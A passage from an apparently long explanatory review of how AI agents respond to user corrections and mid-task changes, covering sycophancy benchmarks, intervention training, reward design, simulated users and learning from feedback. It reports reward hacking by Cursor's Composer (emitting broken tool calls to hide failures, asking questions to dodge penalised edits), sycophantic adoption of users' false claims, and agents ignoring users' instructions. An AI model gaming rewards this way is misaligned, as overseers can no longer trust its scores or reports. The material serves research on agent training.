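It should therefore become less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence in b to about 37%, and it would switch to the answer that is probably wrong. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by close to the right amount.

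*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions to test for sycophancy and its opposite, contextual stubbornness, which means keeping an earlier answer when new information in the context calls for a different one. In the hardest condition, the model would give one answer on its own, a passage in the prompt supports a second, and the user insists on a third without evidence. The benchmark counts the passage's answer as correct.

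Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage 57.1% of the time when the user made no claim. When the user pushed a different answer, it followed the passage 44.0% of the time and adopted the user's answer 22.5% of the time. In the remaining third of these cases, it kept its original answer or gave another wrong one.

Methods that reduce one failure can worsen the other. The table gives results for the same model, averaged over questions with and without a competing source.

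| Method | Adopts the user's false claim | Updates from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filter the prompt before answering | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Boost the influence of context during writing | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| He and colleagues' method | 6.0% | 60.2% |

Their method first has the model quote the user's unsupported claims and the relevant information. It then reduces attention to the claims and increases attention to the information while the model answers. This mainly keeps the model from overlooking the information because of the user's claims. It hardly changes how often the model sticks to its original answer.

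The method requires access to the model's internals, but developers can get part of the benefit from a prompt. In a version of the test where the model had already answered once, Qwen3.8-27B followed the passage rather than the user's claim 31.2% of the time. A system prompt that explained the difference between information and unsupported claims raised this to 61.3%, and the full method reached 75.3%.

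The passages that contradict the model in these tests are deliberately false, so a model that keeps the true answer counts as stubborn. That is reasonable when measuring whether models use the text they are given, but an agent at work should sometimes doubt a document or a user.

### Instructions and hypotheses

Whether an agent should defer to a message depends partly on the kind of message. An organiser who says "The menu must be vegetarian" is setting the goal, which she has the authority to do. The agent can point out that the change will cost 60 in cancellation fees, but it has no evidence that could prove her requirement false.

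A person who tells an agent "The caterer never got our order, I think the email bounced" is offering a hypothesis, and she may be mistaken. The agent should check for a bounce notice, ask the caterer, and tell her what it found. If it accepts her explanation without checking, it might send a second order and end up with two dinners, and if it ignores her and trusts its own record, the company might have none.

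Programmers often tell a coding agent where they think a bug is. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, describes doing this, only for the agent to carry on with its own theory. He draws a useful distinction between a suggestion and an instruction, and says the agent may reject a user's suggestion but should test it first. His brief began with three bugs of his own, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

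Some messages give an instruction based on a diagnosis, such as "Fix the date parser, it's what's breaking the calendar." If the agent finds that the parser works and the calendar has the wrong time zone, it should report this before rewriting the parser, because the user presumably wants a working calendar. If the user instead says "Don't touch the date parser," the agent should obey even if its tests suggest the parser is at fault, and say that it can't fix the bug without permission to edit the parser.

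Users can make testing more likely by asking a question instead of asserting an answer. In an experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a user responded to an agent's decision with a neutral "can you double-check that?" Agents that had complied with the rules stuck to their decision 80% to 100% of the time, while those that had broken them often corrected themselves. GLM tended to do the reverse, abandoning compliant answers and keeping violations. The experiment concerned rules, not bugs, but a user who asks "Can you check whether the email bounced?" is at least requesting evidence before a second order goes out.

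## Training agents to handle interventions

The remedies in the last section mostly change the harness rather than the model. Developers can also train the model to respond better to interventions, but only if its practice runs include them, and most practice runs don't.

### Why fixed goals leave a gap

An agent's policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing its next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each result, and training adjusts the policy to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *SteerSearch*, most openly published methods for training search agents keep the user's question fixed throughout each attempt. Everything in the context then serves one goal, so the agent never practises working out which earlier material is obsolete, and it can score well by continuing what it is already doing.

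An agent trained on fixed questions may keep answering the original question after the user has moved on to a new one, which *SteerSearch* calls answer-target anchoring. Suppose a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the agent finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent may look up the number and still answer with the name of the team.

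Robots have a similar problem. *DeRail* (2026) tests robot policies that follow written instructions by changing the instruction while the robot is moving. One policy completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the change came at step 10, but only 34.4% of the time when it came at step 25. The researchers had deleted the movements planned under the old instruction and cleared the policy's cached context, so the policy had to be responding to the scene itself, such as a gripper already close to a bowl. In demonstrations, a gripper that close usually goes on to pick up the bowl. Even a policy fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often kept reaching for the object when that instruction arrived partway through.

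Half-finished work may affect a language-model agent in the same way. If nearly every training run that reaches a completed payment form ends with a payment, the agent learns to treat a completed form as a reason to pay. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) points out that these agents learned from conversations in which each side waits its turn, so the timing of a message that arrives mid-task is also unfamiliar to them.

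### How Apodex trains for interventions

Apodex (2026) describes how it trained Apodex 1.1, a system released in August for long research and office tasks, to handle messages that arrive during a run. A lead agent divides the task among sub-agents and tracks the work on a task board, which the harness keeps outside the model's context. Each entry records an objective, its status (open, in progress, resolved or cancelled), the entries it depends on, the agents assigned to it, and what they have returned.

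The harness normally delivers a user's message before the lead agent's next model call, even if the lead agent is waiting for sub-agents to report. The lead agent then changes the affected entries on the board, invalidates work that depended on them and notifies the sub-agents concerned. The harness regularly copies the board back into the context so that the plan isn't lost when the context is compacted. The harness accepts a normal final answer only when every active entry is resolved or cancelled.

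That last check helps only if the lead agent records the correction on the board. If the agent replies "Thanks, I'll change it" and edits nothing, no open entry blocks the final answer. The model therefore has to learn what each kind of message should change, and Apodex built practice runs for this called intervention trajectories. The table applies some of Apodex's categories to the dinner.

| Kind of message | Example | Intended response |
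|---|---|---|
| Corrected fact | "The venue seats 60, not 80." | Update the entry and redo what depended on it |
| New priority | "Sort out the caterer first." | Reorder the remaining work |
| Pause | "Hold everything until Monday." | Stop and keep the finished work |
| Progress question | "How many people have replied?" | Answer briefly while the work continues |
| Side question | "What wine goes with risotto?" | Answer and leave the plan alone |

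Other trajectories contain new files, revised methods, limits on sources or tools, changed budgets and deadlines, and preferences about format. The questions matter as much as the corrections, because an agent trained only on corrections might learn to change its plan whenever anyone sends it a message.

In Apodex, a message starts a new task, with a new "task contract", if it materially changes the objective, the required deliverables or the conditions for accepting them. "Sort out the caterer first" leaves the contract unchanged, but "The menu must be vegetarian" starts a new one because it adds a condition for the dinner. The agent still carries over the hotel booking and anything else that remains valid.

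The organiser might not notice the difference, but it affects grading because each grader belongs to one contract. If the software files the vegetarian message under the old contract, a beef dinner can still pass. The boundary isn't always clear. Apodex lists format preferences among ordinary interventions, but a request for a spreadsheet instead of slides changes what the agent has to deliver.

Apodex trains the model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example runs, excluding those in which the agent ignored a tool result or delivered incomplete work. The second stage is reinforcement learning. Software finds where a run started to go wrong, restores the files and programs to their state at that point, and adds a short hint about what to do differently. The model then practises the rest of the task from that state. Apodex uses the hints to teach better decisions and removes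 them when the system is in use, but they may also give the model practice at acting on advice that arrives during a task.

Apodex's own account is the only evidence that the intervention trajectories help, because none of its published results isolates their effect. The evaluation compares version 1.1 with version 1.0, and a single agent with a team, but both pairs differ in many other ways. Apodex lists response to intervention as something to measure but reports no score for it. To test whether the trajectories help, it would have to train one copy of the model with them and one without, then compare how the two respond when interrupted.

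### A recipe for practice runs

Developers can combine methods from several projects into a general recipe.

1. Choose a task that software can grade, and write a change to the request that also changes the right result.
2. Let the current policy start the original task.
3. Stop the run partway and save the state of the files, websites and accounts.
4. Insert a message that announces the change.
5. Let the policy continue several times from the saved state.
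6. Score each continuation against the revised goal, and subtract a penalty for needless rework.
7. Make the choices in the better continuations more likely.
8. Mix in uninterrupted runs, and runs where the message should change nothing.

The first step is easy to get wrong because the change may not affect the correct result. If so, the agent can get full marks without reading the message. For example, withdrawing a request for a projector doesn't affect the score if the grader never checks for one.

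The timing in step three should vary, or the policy may learn to expect a change at a particular moment. *SteerSearch* inserts its messages after a random amount of work. A developer could also tie the message to a stage that every successful run must reach, as Zhang and colleagues do. Choosing that stage at random would make some messages arrive before a booking and some after it.

Scoring is the most important step. Suppose the original request was for a beef menu, the inserted message changes it to a vegetarian one, and the developer forgets to update the grader. Of eight continuations, the six that follow the message and switch to vegetarian food score 0, while the two that ignore it and carry on with beef score 1.

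A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here R_i is the score of continuation i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its choices. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is +1.73 for continuations that ignore the message and −0.58 for those that follow it. Each update therefore makes the agent more likely to ignore the user. With the revised goal, A_i for the same eight continuations is −1.73 for ignoring the message and +0.58 for following it.

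Even if the original request didn't mention food, the old grader gives the agent no extra reward for following the message, because every dinner passes. Any penalty for additional steps then makes the agent score higher by continuing with the beef.

The penalty for rework also needs care. One possible score is

$$R = G_{\text{new}} - \lambda \max(0,\; C - C_{\min})$$

G_new is 1 if the result meets the revised goal and 0 otherwise. C is the cost of the work the agent undid or discarded, C_min is the minimum cost the change requires, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the eight-step dinner example from the section on repair, restarting cost 118, rolling back cost 74 and selective repair cost 61. If 61 is the minimum and λ is 0.005, the scores are as follows.

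| Response to the message | Scored against the original goal | Scored against the revised goal, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with beef | 1 | 0 |
| Restart everything | 0 | 0.72 |
| Roll back to the first conflict | 0 | 0.94 |
| Repair only what the change affects | 0 | 1 |

The formula subtracts C_min because some rework is necessary. If the developer penalised all rework, with λ at 0.02, selective repair would score 1 − 0.02 × 61, or −0.22. Carrying on with beef would score 0, so the agent would again learn to ignore the organiser. In a simulated task, the developer can often work out C_min from how the task was built. Otherwise, the least rework in any successful continuation in the group gives a rough estimate.

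### Evidence that practice helps

*SteerSearch* provides the comparison that Apodex lacks. The researchers trained the same small models in two ways, with the same search tool and amount of training. One version practised only on fixed questions, using an existing method called Search-R1, while the other practised on a mix of fixed questions and questions that changed during the search.

In the interrupted runs, the software also deleted from the context any answer the model gave before the last question arrived, so that an early answer couldn't anchor the final one. It kept the reasoning and search results that led to the deleted answer.

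A variant added a second reward for reasoning that moves towards the new question. For each passage of reasoning h written after a message, software measures

$$\Delta(h) = \mathrm{sim}(h, p) - \mathrm{sim}(h, n)$$

where p is the text of the user's goals including the new message, n is the text before it, and sim measures similarity of meaning. A passage closer to the updated goals raises the reward.

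| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions that change mid-run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed questions only | 40.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with interventions | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with interventions and the second reward | 41.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed questions only | 47.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with interventions | 47.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with interventions and the second reward | 47.7% | 45.1% |

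Training with interventions helped both models, the weaker one far more, and didn't make either worse at ordinary questions. The second reward mattered a lot for Qwen2.5 but very little for Qwen3. That reward may also be easy to earn, since reasoning that repeats the user's new words will resemble the new goal even if the agent's next action doesn't serve it.

This is good evidence that the gap comes partly from training, but the interventions were easy to absorb. Most were follow-up questions that built on what the agent had already found, so earlier evidence stayed useful and the agent had no external actions to undo. The researchers also built the training and test messages in similar ways, though they report gains on natural conversations too. It is still unknown whether the same training would teach an agent to reverse something it had already arranged, such as by cancelling a caterer.

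*DeRail* suggests a way to generate good practice runs when the policy rarely succeeds after a change of instruction. At each step, the software computes the policy's action under the new instruction and under a competing one, often the old one, then exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 3 cm towards the red block under the old instruction, and would still move it 2 cm that way under the new one, which names the blue block. With a weight of 4 on the difference, the corrected movement is 2 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −2, or 2 cm away from the red block.

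In one set of simulated tasks, this raised a policy's success rate after a change in instructions from 5.8% to 54.6% without any training. The researchers then trained the policy on its successful corrected runs, using only the part of each run after the change. This improved the policy more than training on the same number of its own uncorrected successes, and the advantage held when instructions changed later in the run than they had in training.

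### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

A different approach is to train the model to need fewer corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that standard training rewards each reply by itself, which favours a complete answer over a question that would have prevented a mistake. They score a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

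MR is the multiturn-aware reward for reply m, which the model gives after conversation h with a user whose goal is g. Another model plays the user, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns, f. R* scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a judge's rating of how engaging it was, then subtracting a penalty for length. The software samples several continuations and averages their scores.

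For example, the dinner agent could book a beef menu at once or ask whether anyone has dietary requirements. A grader that scores only the next reply might give the booking 0.8 and the question 0.2. But suppose half of all organisers want vegetarian food. If booking at once leads to a final score of 0.9 when beef is fine and 0.3 when the agent has to cancel, it averages 0.6. If asking first leads to 0.8 either way, the question is the better reply.

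The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged questions. The table gives results for the version that produced their headline figures.

| Task | Measure | Prompted model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | Similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | Tests passed | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

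The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The gain in "interactivity" is larger, at 46.3%, but a language model judged it, and training had used a similar judgement as a reward.

More convincing evidence comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained model. Participants liked being asked about things they hadn't considered, though one complained of having to repeat information.

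CollabLLM can also ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the original model, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. For an agent with hours of work ahead, a few unnecessary questions are probably worthwhile if they prevent a wrong booking.

Wu and colleagues didn't test messages that arrive while an agent is working. Asking questions also can't reveal a requirement that the organiser hasn't thought of yet. The same kind of reward could still help in both cases, because it counts later consequences. If the simulated organisers sometimes changed their minds, an agent that booked refundable rooms would score better on average than one that didn't.

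### Practising on simulated users

Hiring people to interrupt thousands of training runs would be slow and expensive, so developers use language models to play the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes this shift in reinforcement learning for agents, with systems such as SWEET-RL, which trains an agent against a simulated collaborator, and UserRL, which provides a range of practice settings. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders these methods by how demanding the simulated user is, from cooperative customers to vague or emotional users and users with persistent personalities.

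Some recent projects train the simulator as well. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user, freezes it and lets the agent practise on it with GRPO. It also turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes on individual replies, which the agent learns from but can't see while talking to the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user rate the assistant after every turn, so scores are available before the conversation ends.

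These methods teach an agent to cope with another person, but not necessarily one who changes course. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated user's prompt marks changes of mind as "rare". Agents need more practice with changes than normal use would provide, just as pilots practise engine failures far more often than engines fail. The low rate may still be realistic, since users changed the goal in fewer than one in ten of the *SWE-chat* sessions. Simulated users also usually speak only after the agent has finished its turn, so the agent gets no practice with messages that arrive while it is working.

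### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. Each person played a customer who wanted, for example, to change a flight or return an order, and the same agent handled every request.

The simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with. It succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with them, compared with 63.6% with people. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start, whereas people often gave a few and waited. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages. People were also more likely to complain, while simulated customers more often suggested another approach.

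An agent that practises with customers who say everything at the start will rarely have to handle a requirement added later. The corrections it does receive will be polite and complete, while real ones can be as brief as "no, the other one".

Making simulated users realistic takes more than telling them to be difficult. When the researchers wrote a prompt based on their findings, some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training a model to imitate users may not solve the problem either. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents did significantly worse with a simulator trained to sound realistic. But Zhou and colleagues also saw low success rates with four specially trained simulators and concluded that these simulators were bad at following their instructions,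 so an agent's failure doesn't necessarily mean the simulated user is realistic.

τ-bench's automatic grader is also a problem. It checks whether the database ends in exactly the right state, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pass a check whose results often differ from the customer's judgment. That judgment can also be wrong, since a customer may believe a refund went through when it didn't.

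A second comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also had people in four countries attempt 18 retail tasks with the agent. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five. Some of the difference between the simulated and human results would appear with any simulator, because five attempts give only a rough idea of how hard a task is, and tasks picked for extreme results tend to have less extreme results when tried again.

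The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and simulated users predicted its results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent trained on simulated users who all write alike may learn to handle corrections in that style but miss them in others.

In both studies, paid participants played customers, so the figures may not apply to programmers correcting their own agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to test it. For interventions, the first set could come from logs like those in *SWE-chat*.

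### Older work on learning from corrections

Researchers were training models to accept corrections before language-model agents existed. One line of this research began with image classifiers that first predict concepts a person can check, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the species. A person can correct a wrong concept, but a classifier trained without corrections may make little use of it. Intervention-aware concept embedding models, introduced in 2023, simulate corrections during training and penalise mistakes more heavily after a correction. Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to neural networks that have no built-in layer of concepts.

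Work on robots and self-driving cars used interventions from real people. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the learner drive and takes over when it gets into trouble. The system adds the person's actions to its training data and learns to imitate them. This shows the learner how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving rarely do. The method works well only if the person is a good driver.

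RLIF, from 2023, treats a human takeover as a penalty and uses reinforcement learning to avoid whatever led to it. The person still has to recognise trouble but no longer has to be an expert at getting out of it. HIL-SERL, from 2024, combined human corrections with reinforcement learning to teach real robots precise assembly tasks.

If the dinner agent's organiser switches the menu on the caterer's website herself, an HG-DAgger-style system would learn to make the same change, while an RLIF-style system would learn to avoid the actions that made her step in. The second method needs less from her, but it rewards the agent whenever she doesn't intervene, even if she just hasn't noticed the beef.

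## Learning from users' corrections in everyday use

Developers of popular agents don't have to simulate every correction, because real users supply them all the time. Suppose the organiser has told her agent that company dinners must be vegetarian. She shouldn't have to say it again before the next dinner. There are three ways to make her correction outlast the run:

- Software stores the preference as text and shows it to the model in her later tasks.
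- The developer trains the model that everyone uses on corrections from many people.
- The developer trains a separate version of the model on her corrections alone.

Training on a user's message requires a way to turn it into a training signal. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information in a user's next message. "Thanks, looks good" is evaluative, because it shows only whether the agent did well, and it can be turned into a score. "You should have checked the file first" is also directive, because it shows what the agent should have done instead, so it can indicate which words or actions to change.

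### Storing a preference as text

Early work on this learned from edits. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied writing assistants, whose users often fix a draft themselves instead of asking for a new one. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit as evidence of a preference the user hasn't stated. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works like this:

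1. The user asks for a summary or an email.
2. The software finds the most similar earlier requests, and a language model merges the preferences it inferred from them.
3. The agent writes a draft that follows the merged preference.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edits are substantial, the language model infers a preference that would explain them. Otherwise, the software assumes that the preference it used was right. Either way, it stores the preference with the request.

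The researchers measured the user's effort by counting the tokens they inserted, deleted or replaced. Over 200 requests, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced this effort by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. On summaries, the simulated user still changed about 33,000 tokens with CIPHER, compared with 6,600 when the assistant knew the user's true preferences.

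The simulated user wanted different styles for different documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a children's story for news. A method that inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it to every document did worse on summaries than a method that learned nothing (65,000 tokens against 48,000). Applying a correction too widely can therefore be worse than forgetting it. The organiser, for example, may want vegetarian food at company dinners but not at her brother's birthday.

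More recent work tests whether agents act on stored corrections in later tasks. *TellOnce*, which named the access–compliance gap, took corrections from one programmer's history and gave them to agents in several forms. The table shows how often six models followed the relevant preferences on new tasks.

| What the agent receives | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
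| All the preferences, written as rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check on whether the agent followed them | 70.1% |

The paper's headline figure is that agents with Mem0 violate 57.5% of preferences, but some of those violations may have occurred because Mem0 didn't retrieve the relevant memory, rather than because the agent didn't follow it. The 55.0% violation rate for agents with every rule in their context is better evidence that agents don't follow preferences, because those agents didn't depend on retrieval.

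In a larger test, simulated users corrected an agent during a set of learning tasks. The agent then did new tasks with its memory frozen and no further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in every round without memory, in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0 and in 39.2% with TellOnce. Its task scores hardly changed.

Most of that improvement came from pasting TellOnce's rules into the prompt, which reduced violations to 58.7% without any checks. Turning a correction into a clear rule seems to matter at least as much as enforcing it. TellOnce doesn't save instructions that apply only to the current task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the user's meaning is unclear. A user's current instructions override the stored rules.

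These tests are short compared with the months someone might use an assistant. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) has a test set of 500 sessions with 20 users. The test carries the agent's memory and application state from one session to the next without correcting either, so an early mistake can affect later work. When a task depends on older evidence, the connections in memory become more fragmented or contradictory.

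Better results on later tasks also don't prove that memory helped, since the agent might have done well without it. *PAST-Bench* (2026) therefore includes runs with the memory switched off. A developer could test the vegetarian rule the same way, to check that the agent isn't choosing a vegetarian caterer only because it was the first result.

### Training a shared model on many users' messages

Stored text helps only the person who gave the correction, but many corrections describe mistakes that would bother anyone. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such messages to train Llama-3.1-8B, drawing them from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the user tried again with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?"

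Their main method has five steps.

1. A language model classifies each follow-up message and picks out those that contain feedback.
2. A language model summarises the user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes answers with statistics.
3. Llama rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite marked as better.
4. A reward model, which scores answers, compares the two. The software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and also filters out low-quality examples.
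5. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely for a user with that persona.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which increases

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^{+} - r^{-})\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)}$$

Here x is the conversation, p is the persona and y is an answer. The value r compares how likely the trained model π and a frozen copy, π_ref, are to give that answer. DPO widens the gap between r⁺ for the rewrite and r⁻ for the original. The function σ converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the gap counts.

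For the many requests that have no useful follow-up, the researchers had Llama write 64 answers, scored them with a reward model that could see the persona, and trained on the best and worst.

OpenAI's o3 model evaluated the results by comparing each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The table shows how often o3 rated the new answer better overall.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
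|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.5% |
| New answers written without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Answers rewritten using the feedback | 52.0% |
| Answers scored against the persona | 51.3% |

The second row separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of extra training. Training on the rewrites raised the score by 19.5 points, but the score rose by 13.8 points even when the model wasn't shown what users had said. The content of the corrections added the other 5.7 points, a useful gain but much smaller than the total suggests.

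Without the quality filters, the gain on this test shrank to 2.5 points. One reason may be that the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' replies, so a user's complaint might refer to a mistake that Llama hadn't made. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from ten users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewrites and the reward model. They let the model reread its own answer with the user's next message added to the prompt, then compare the probability of each token with and without that message:

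$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The user's message is o, and y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. If the message makes a token less likely, A_i is negative and training discourages that token. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user then objects that they wanted only yes or no. Given this objection, the model would probably have stopped after "YES", so training discourages the words that follow.

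Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained feedback raised its score from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced gains about half as large and slightly lowered the model's score on difficult prompts. The method seems to work with noisy data, but it works better when the conversations are selected for feedback.

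### Retraining every five hours

Some companies already train models on their users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

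Speed matters because users are then responding to the model that Cursor is training, or to one very close to it. Feedback on an older version may concern mistakes the current one no longer makes.

In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no absolute rates or margins of error, so it's hard to know how much difference users would notice.

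Composer also found two ways to score well without doing better work. One involved broken tool calls, which Cursor originally left out of the training data. Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

The other case is harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which can prevent mistakes. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the number of edits had dropped sharply, and changed the reward.

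Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users want working code. They are right that a higher score must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both of these cases it didn't.

### Training a model for one person

Training can also adapt a model to a single user. OpenClaw-RL is software for training agents, including personal ones, while people use them. After each action, a separate model reads what happened next and rates the action as good, bad or neutral. If the next message contains a useful correction, that model also writes a short hint. The software compares how the agent would have responded with and without the hint, then trains it towards the response with the hint. The rating applies to the whole action, while the hint can affect individual tokens.

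Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's opening reply met the user's preferences three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three | A separate model for each |
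|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had their own model, training was no faster on average than storing notes. For the student, training took 19.2 sessions, while Mem0 took 13.4. Training had an advantage only when the users shared a model, perhaps because the model could learn from all three users and their preferences applied to different jobs. If one user had wanted bold headings in the same documents where another wanted none, sharing might have hurt both.

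Kleine Buening and colleagues report faster progress on a simpler task, writing summaries for a simulated user who liked them short and casual. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. However, the same model played both the user and the judge.

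Gao and colleagues give good reasons to prefer text to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large model separately for millions of people is expensive, and it can undo safety properties that the developer tested before release. The organiser can also read and change a note that says "vegetarian menus", but she can't inspect a preference stored in the model's weights. Training has one clear advantage in that it doesn't use up space in the context, though this hardly matters for a handful of preferences.

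### Which of the twelve actions was wrong?

Training on a correction also requires working out what it refers to, which is harder after the agent has taken many actions. Suppose the organiser asks for place cards, and the folder contains two guest lists, `guests.csv` and `guests-v2.csv`. After twelve actions, the agent says the cards are ready. She replies, "No, use the other file."

| Action | What the agent did | Was it a mistake? |
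|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the files in the folder | No |
| 2 | Opened `guests.csv` | Yes |
| 3 | Counted the names | Only because the list was wrong |
| 4 | Opened a card template | No |
| 5–10 | Filled in the cards | Only because the list was wrong |
| 11 | Checked the spelling | No |
| 12 | Announced that the cards were ready | Partly, since it didn't mention which list it had used |

Even this table is right only if she means the guest list. If the folder also held two templates, she might be objecting to action four. If she added the second list while the agent was working, action two wasn't a mistake.

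The simplest training method gives the whole run one bad score, which discourages all twelve actions, including the spelling check. Over thousands of runs, these errors tend to cancel out, because agents also check spelling in runs that users like. One organiser won't supply thousands of runs, so this method suits a shared model better than a personal one.

In OpenClaw-RL, a judge rates each action by what comes immediately after it. Action two opened `guests.csv` and produced a list of names, so the judge would probably rate it well. The organiser's message comes after action twelve, the announcement that the cards are ready, so the agent would mainly learn not to make that announcement.

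Kleine Buening and colleagues' method could also cover earlier actions if a developer applied it to the entire run. The model would then reread action two with the organiser's message, "No, use the other file", in its prompt. At that point in the run it hadn't opened either list, so it couldn't tell which file was the "other" one, and the probability of opening `guests.csv` might barely change. The message would make sense only once that file was open, so the penalty would fall on the later actions that used it.

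A developer could fix this by rewriting the message as a hint, "Use `guests-v2.csv`", much as OpenClaw-RL does, and then rereading the whole run with that hint. Suppose the hint lowers the probability of action two, opening `guests.csv`, from 0.6 to 0.05. The signal for that action is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. If the probability of filling in a card from the open list falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its signal is only about −0.25. The hint doesn't change the probability of listing the files, so that signal is zero. Action two therefore gets most of the negative signal. This approach would need testing on long runs, because Kleine Buening and colleagues studied conversations, and OpenClaw-RL applies each hint only to the turn just before the user's message.

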